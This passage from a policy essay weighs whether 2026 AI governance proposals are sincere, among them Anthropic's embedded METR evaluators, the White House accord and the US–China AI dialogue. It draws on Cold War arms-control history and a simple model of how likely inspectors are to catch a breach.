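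In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would first admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the access of an employee, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Amodei called the first step the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now".

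Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied on social media that embedded evaluators were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026).

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its own models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and put a committee of its board in charge. The signers added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

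The American and Chinese governments had announced the fifth proposal a few days earlier, after Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts. The White House said that the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and would open a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese text is almost the same, but it has "AI Dialogue" as the name and "in November 2026" as the date.

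At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang made a broader proposal, for a world AI cooperation organisation. The plan was for a forum, with no inspection terms that Washington could accept or refuse. Like the Stockholm appeal of 1950, it therefore offers little evidence of whether it was sincere.

### What the evaluators may see

Of the five proposals, Amodei's first step has gone furthest. On 15 October, about a month after his essay, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help criminals and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Outsiders would therefore see the evidence and publish their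 conclusions.

According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), a Reuters report published by CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what the company removed.

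Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. A company that wanted only the credit for its offer could have prolonged the argument over publication until METR gave up. Anthropic instead eased its terms, as a sincere proposer tends to do when acceptance is near.

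Other evaluators have less freedom. METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving the nonprofit more access afterwards.

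Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026) that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and Krell answered that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He still preferred having the six to having none. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the news the best he had seen all week.

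Krell is probably right that six people will miss a good deal, but they may be enough to make deception risky, because a company that hid a serious incident from them would also have to hide it from the colleagues they work beside. Another weakness, which experts raised with Reuters, is that Anthropic chose its own evaluators. Khrushchev offered "invitational" inspections in 1963 on a similar principle, but his inspectors would have needed a new invitation for each site, while METR's staff can use their access from day to day.

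METR's reports from inside Anthropic will be better evidence of the company's sincerity than its announcement, especially if one of them is unflattering. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a damaging report would cost it more than the office space did. It has given up some control by inviting outsiders whom it cannot veto. Altman's pledge would be equally good evidence if OpenAI gave outsiders similar rights. He risked very little by making the promise on social media, and he made it when his main rival was winning praise for the same idea.

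### An accord among the inspected

The White House accord cannot have been designed to be refused, because its terms bind only the people who signed it. It could instead have been meant to make a law seem unnecessary. Even the sympathetic Western Journal wrote that the White House was trying to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

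The four promises contain no deadline, sum of money or penalty. Each company can choose its own auditor and decide what it examines. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026), the document sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A company that signed insincerely could hire a friendly firm, give it a narrow task and truthfully say that it had complied.

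Anthropic's executives could point to METR as their way of carrying out the accord, so the text means more at one company than at another. Readers can compare the six signers by looking for the auditor's name, the terms of its access and its right to publish. Outsiders cannot yet see whether a board committee acts on what it hears.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue on AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

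Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* (2026) reports that the Chinese account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI, and that Washington had not yet published its own. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

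VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The agreement would be very hard to check in any case. An inspector can count missiles at a base, but would have to read an army's orders and computer logs to learn whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation.

It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation was the exchange that both governments had promised for November. Their joint Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). No comparable announcement of a session on AI is known. The difference suggests that AI was a lower priority than farm goods and tariffs, though a delay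 of some weeks would not show bad faith, since officials often miss such dates.

Both governments had reasons to hold the talks that had little to do with AI safety, which Iklé called side effects. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before the summit, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". An AI dialogue helps keep relations friendly while Beijing tries to do that. Trump could show that he was managing a danger that worried voters without accepting any limit.

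### The signs applied

The table applies the seven signs from the Cold War cases to the four proposals with a full text. The third sign, preparing ratification, becomes preparing a law.

| Sign | Employees' letter, July | Anthropic's evaluators, September | White House accord, September | US–China dialogue, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept the same inspection at home | Yes: the signers' own employers would be checked | Yes, with some information excluded | Partly: each company picks its auditor | Does not apply: no inspection proposed |
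| Paid to develop methods | No: asks the government to act | Partly: equipment, office space and staff time | No sum named | No sum named |
| Prepared a law | No: asks for government action | Outline of a law in November | Mentions the possibility | No |
| Small, separable first step | Yes: tools before any limit | Yes | Yes | Yes: a channel for incidents |
| Went to the other side privately first | No | Yes: a year of earlier work with METR | No evidence | Yes: announced after a summit |
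| Answered counter-offers | None made | Yes, on the right to publish | None made | Each side kept its own wording |
| Conduct as acceptance neared | Never tested | Eased its terms | Signed, but hard to check | Never tested |

Anthropic's offer does best, partly because it is the easiest to carry out. The company needed only METR's consent, not a concession from a rival, a vote in Congress or a Chinese signature. The offer's score shows that Anthropic wanted evaluators, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the company would accept a limit on its speed, which is the step that would cost it money.

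The employees' letter scores poorly because most of the signs of sincerity depend on powers that employees lack, such as financing an inspection agency or submitting a bill. Signing was still slight evidence of sincerity, since it carried some risk for people whose salaries and shares depend on the companies they want to slow down. That risk fell once those companies endorsed the letter.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* took a step towards a limit by outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI systems that build their own successors, and a slower pace for the most advanced work. He said Anthropic had begun to follow these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise the steps later. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), reads the list as a minimum, since Amodei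 also opposed a broad federal override of other laws. An outline is easier to write than a bill, and readers would learn more from a numerical speed limit with a named agency to enforce it.

### A leader who asks others to slow down

A company that proposes a slowdown while it is ahead has an obvious motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's worry might be genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares on the promise of enormous revenue. He asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Other readers took Amodei's essay for marketing.

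Amodei openly wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In 1955 Stassen recommended his freeze on nuclear weapons partly because it would preserve American superiority, which gave Moscow reason to object.

An advantage like this gives the proposer more reason to want acceptance, as it did for Eisenhower with the Open Skies flights. If rivals accept a slowdown, Anthropic keeps its lead and spends less on the race, and if they refuse, it has a reputation for caution. The proposal therefore looks more like one that benefits Anthropic whatever its rivals do than one designed to be refused. It is unclear whether Anthropic would still support a slowdown after falling behind. Amodei says his company has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its principles. Mowshowitz says it has done so only some of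 the time.

If Anthropic's plan had contained a joker aimed at its rivals, they should have complained. Instead, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). Musk doubted that research itself would slow, but said companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. The rivals may have found it safe to praise the plan because its demanding steps depended on governments that were unlikely to act. Romero reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

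### How AI differs from missiles

In the Cold War one government proposed terms and a rival refused them, but in 2026 companies asked to be controlled and the government that would have to control them was reluctant. Trump seems willing to let Washington hold back American models, but not to let an international body do it. Fortune (2026) reported that his administration had spent two months restricting advanced models and releasing them selectively, and that Anthropic had suspended two of its own for several weeks to comply with export controls. At Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

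Companies also face a legal obstacle that Truman and Stalin did not. Competitors who agree to limit output may break competition law, which is probably why Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and needed government support. The legal difficulty is real, even if a company can also use it as an excuse for inaction.

The need for secrecy is more evenly shared than it was in 1955, when inspectors threatened Moscow far more than Washington. American companies guard their training methods closely, and the Chinese government guards much of what its laboratories and army do. An inspector who learned how a company trains its best model could help a competitor build one, much as an inspector who saw a Soviet missile base learned where to aim. The security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe may therefore hold for both countries. Anthropic kept its model architecture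 from METR, a friendly American nonprofit, so it is very unlikely to show it to a Chinese official.

A slowdown is harder to verify than a ban. Under the 1987 treaty, any medium-range missile found after the deadline was a violation. Amodei's plan allows training to continue at a reasonable speed, so inspectors would have to tell apart permitted and forbidden work on the same machines.

The speed of the field also raises the standard that inspectors have to meet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that might all prefer to slow down, although none can afford to do so alone. The earlier example of that game assumed that everyone notices cheating at once. Suppose instead that inspectors catch a secret breach with probability *q* in each round, after which both sides race for good. Keeping the limit is worth *R*/(1 − *d*).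 Breaking it in secret is worth *V*, where

*V* = *T* + *d*[*qP*/(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*V*].

Solving for *V* and comparing the two, a company keeps the limit when

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*T* − *R*)/[*d*(*R* − *P*)].

With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 for *T*, *R* and *P*, this becomes *q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d*. A company that values each round at 90% of the one before will comply if its chance of being caught is at least 11%. At 60%, the chance must be at least 67%. Below 50%, even certain detection is not enough. Someone who believes that the next year will decide who leads for good gives later rounds very little weight, so inspection that would have restrained a missile programme might not restrain an AI company. If a government is in Deadlock, meaning it prefers the race to a mutual slowdown, no value of *q* will help. Trump's remark about winning sounds like one of these two positions, but presidents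 also say such things when they are bargaining.

### Where a joker could hide

Only a few companies can make the specialised chips used to train advanced AI models. Under proposals for verifying a limit on AI, governments could track these chips, monitor the data centres that hold them, send inspectors or resident evaluators, and protect employees who report a secret project.

Inspection by outsiders stationed on site has begun on a small scale. Employees are a promising source of information in the United States, where more than a thousand have signed the July letter. In October METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, so that they could raise concerns without going to the press. Employees in China have produced no similar letter, and one who reported a secret government project would take a far greater risk.

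Chip monitoring is less tested. An observer can find a large data centre by its size and electricity use, but from outside it looks much the same whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Engineers have suggested chips that record their own work and report it in a form the owner cannot alter, but no government has yet relied on such a record from a rival.

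A government that wanted to avoid a slowdown could therefore say it would accept one as soon as inspectors could verify Chinese compliance, and then leave the verification methods undeveloped. Suppose a deal has to wait for three new methods, and each has a 50% chance of being ready in two years if the government funds the work and a 10% chance if it does not. The chance that all three will be ready is 12.5% with funding and 0.1% without it. The offer is worded the same either way, and the deal can stall without the other side refusing it, so the best way to find this kind of joker is to read the government's budgets.

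Carrying out the recommendations of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would provide evidence of sincerity. IFP wants the American government to use its dialogue with China to "prepare verification measures", and it wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. If American and Chinese officials began joint tests of a monitoring method, they would be spending money on something useful mainly under an agreement.

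Spending on verification technology is weak evidence of sincerity if the technology would be useful without an agreement. A chip that reports its location would help Washington enforce its export controls whether or not China signed anything, just as the U-2 gave Eisenhower photographs without a treaty. Spending on a method for showing Chinese inspectors what American data centres are doing would be much better evidence, because the method would have almost no other use.

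Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a list of tools that policymakers would need for a deliberate slowdown. It includes controls on chips, but also tracking important researchers and monitoring their computers and work. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other monitor its scientists this way. Anyone who insisted on the whole list before agreeing to a slowdown would be adding a joker, a condition the other side is likely to refuse, whether they meant to or not. Clark presents these as tools for governments to choose from, and a treaty could work with a few of them.

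Export controls are the part of Amodei's plan that Beijing is least likely to accept. In November he wanted Washington to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". His September essay had already backed restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted by Romero, called the essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

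The clause resembles the Soviet demand of May 1955 that foreign bases close, which the West could not accept without dissolving its alliances. But the clause was in Amodei's plan from the start, not added when China came closer to agreeing, and it matches American policy on chips, so it is weak evidence that the proposal is insincere. It may still prevent an agreement. Moscow refused a freeze in 1964 that would have left it behind, and accepted limits in 1972 after it had caught up. Chinese leaders who expect to catch up have a similar reason to wait. Amodei also wrote that the three steps need not follow in strict order, so a Chinese refusal would not stop evaluators from working in American companies.

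Outside government, researchers have drafted full treaties to prevent the building of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One draft acknowledges that it would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. People writing propaganda would have little reason to list these drawbacks, so the list is fairly good evidence that the researchers want the treaty. But they would not have to surrender chips or admit inspectors themselves, so their sincerity is not evidence of any government's.

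### When a posture becomes a policy

Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal was partly publicity at first, but it led to a working agency, the IAEA. The AI proposals could also produce working institutions, even if some were made partly to appeal to voters or investors.

Part of this has already happened with the evaluators. Anthropic publicly promised to admit outside evaluators when safety was in the news, and a month later six of them had desks in its offices. Altman promised within days to match it, and the accord then included a weaker form of outside auditing for all six companies. Each promise made it more awkward for a rival to do nothing. Amodei says he has relied on this effect for years, asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them. Washington could praise inspection for years in the 1950s without admitting an inspector, but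 a company that promises to admit evaluators can be asked within weeks who they are.

Voters may also force governments to go further than they intended. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote in November that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency". If many voters came to agree with her, they could use the accord's sentence about turning its promises into law, because the companies have already signed it.

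The dialogue between Washington and Beijing has the furthest to go. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Bessent's plan to compare methods of testing models would be a modest start, since each government could describe its tests without revealing how a company built its model. Western and Soviet scientists held similar technical talks in 1958 and worked out how to detect nuclear explosions before their governments began negotiating a test ban.
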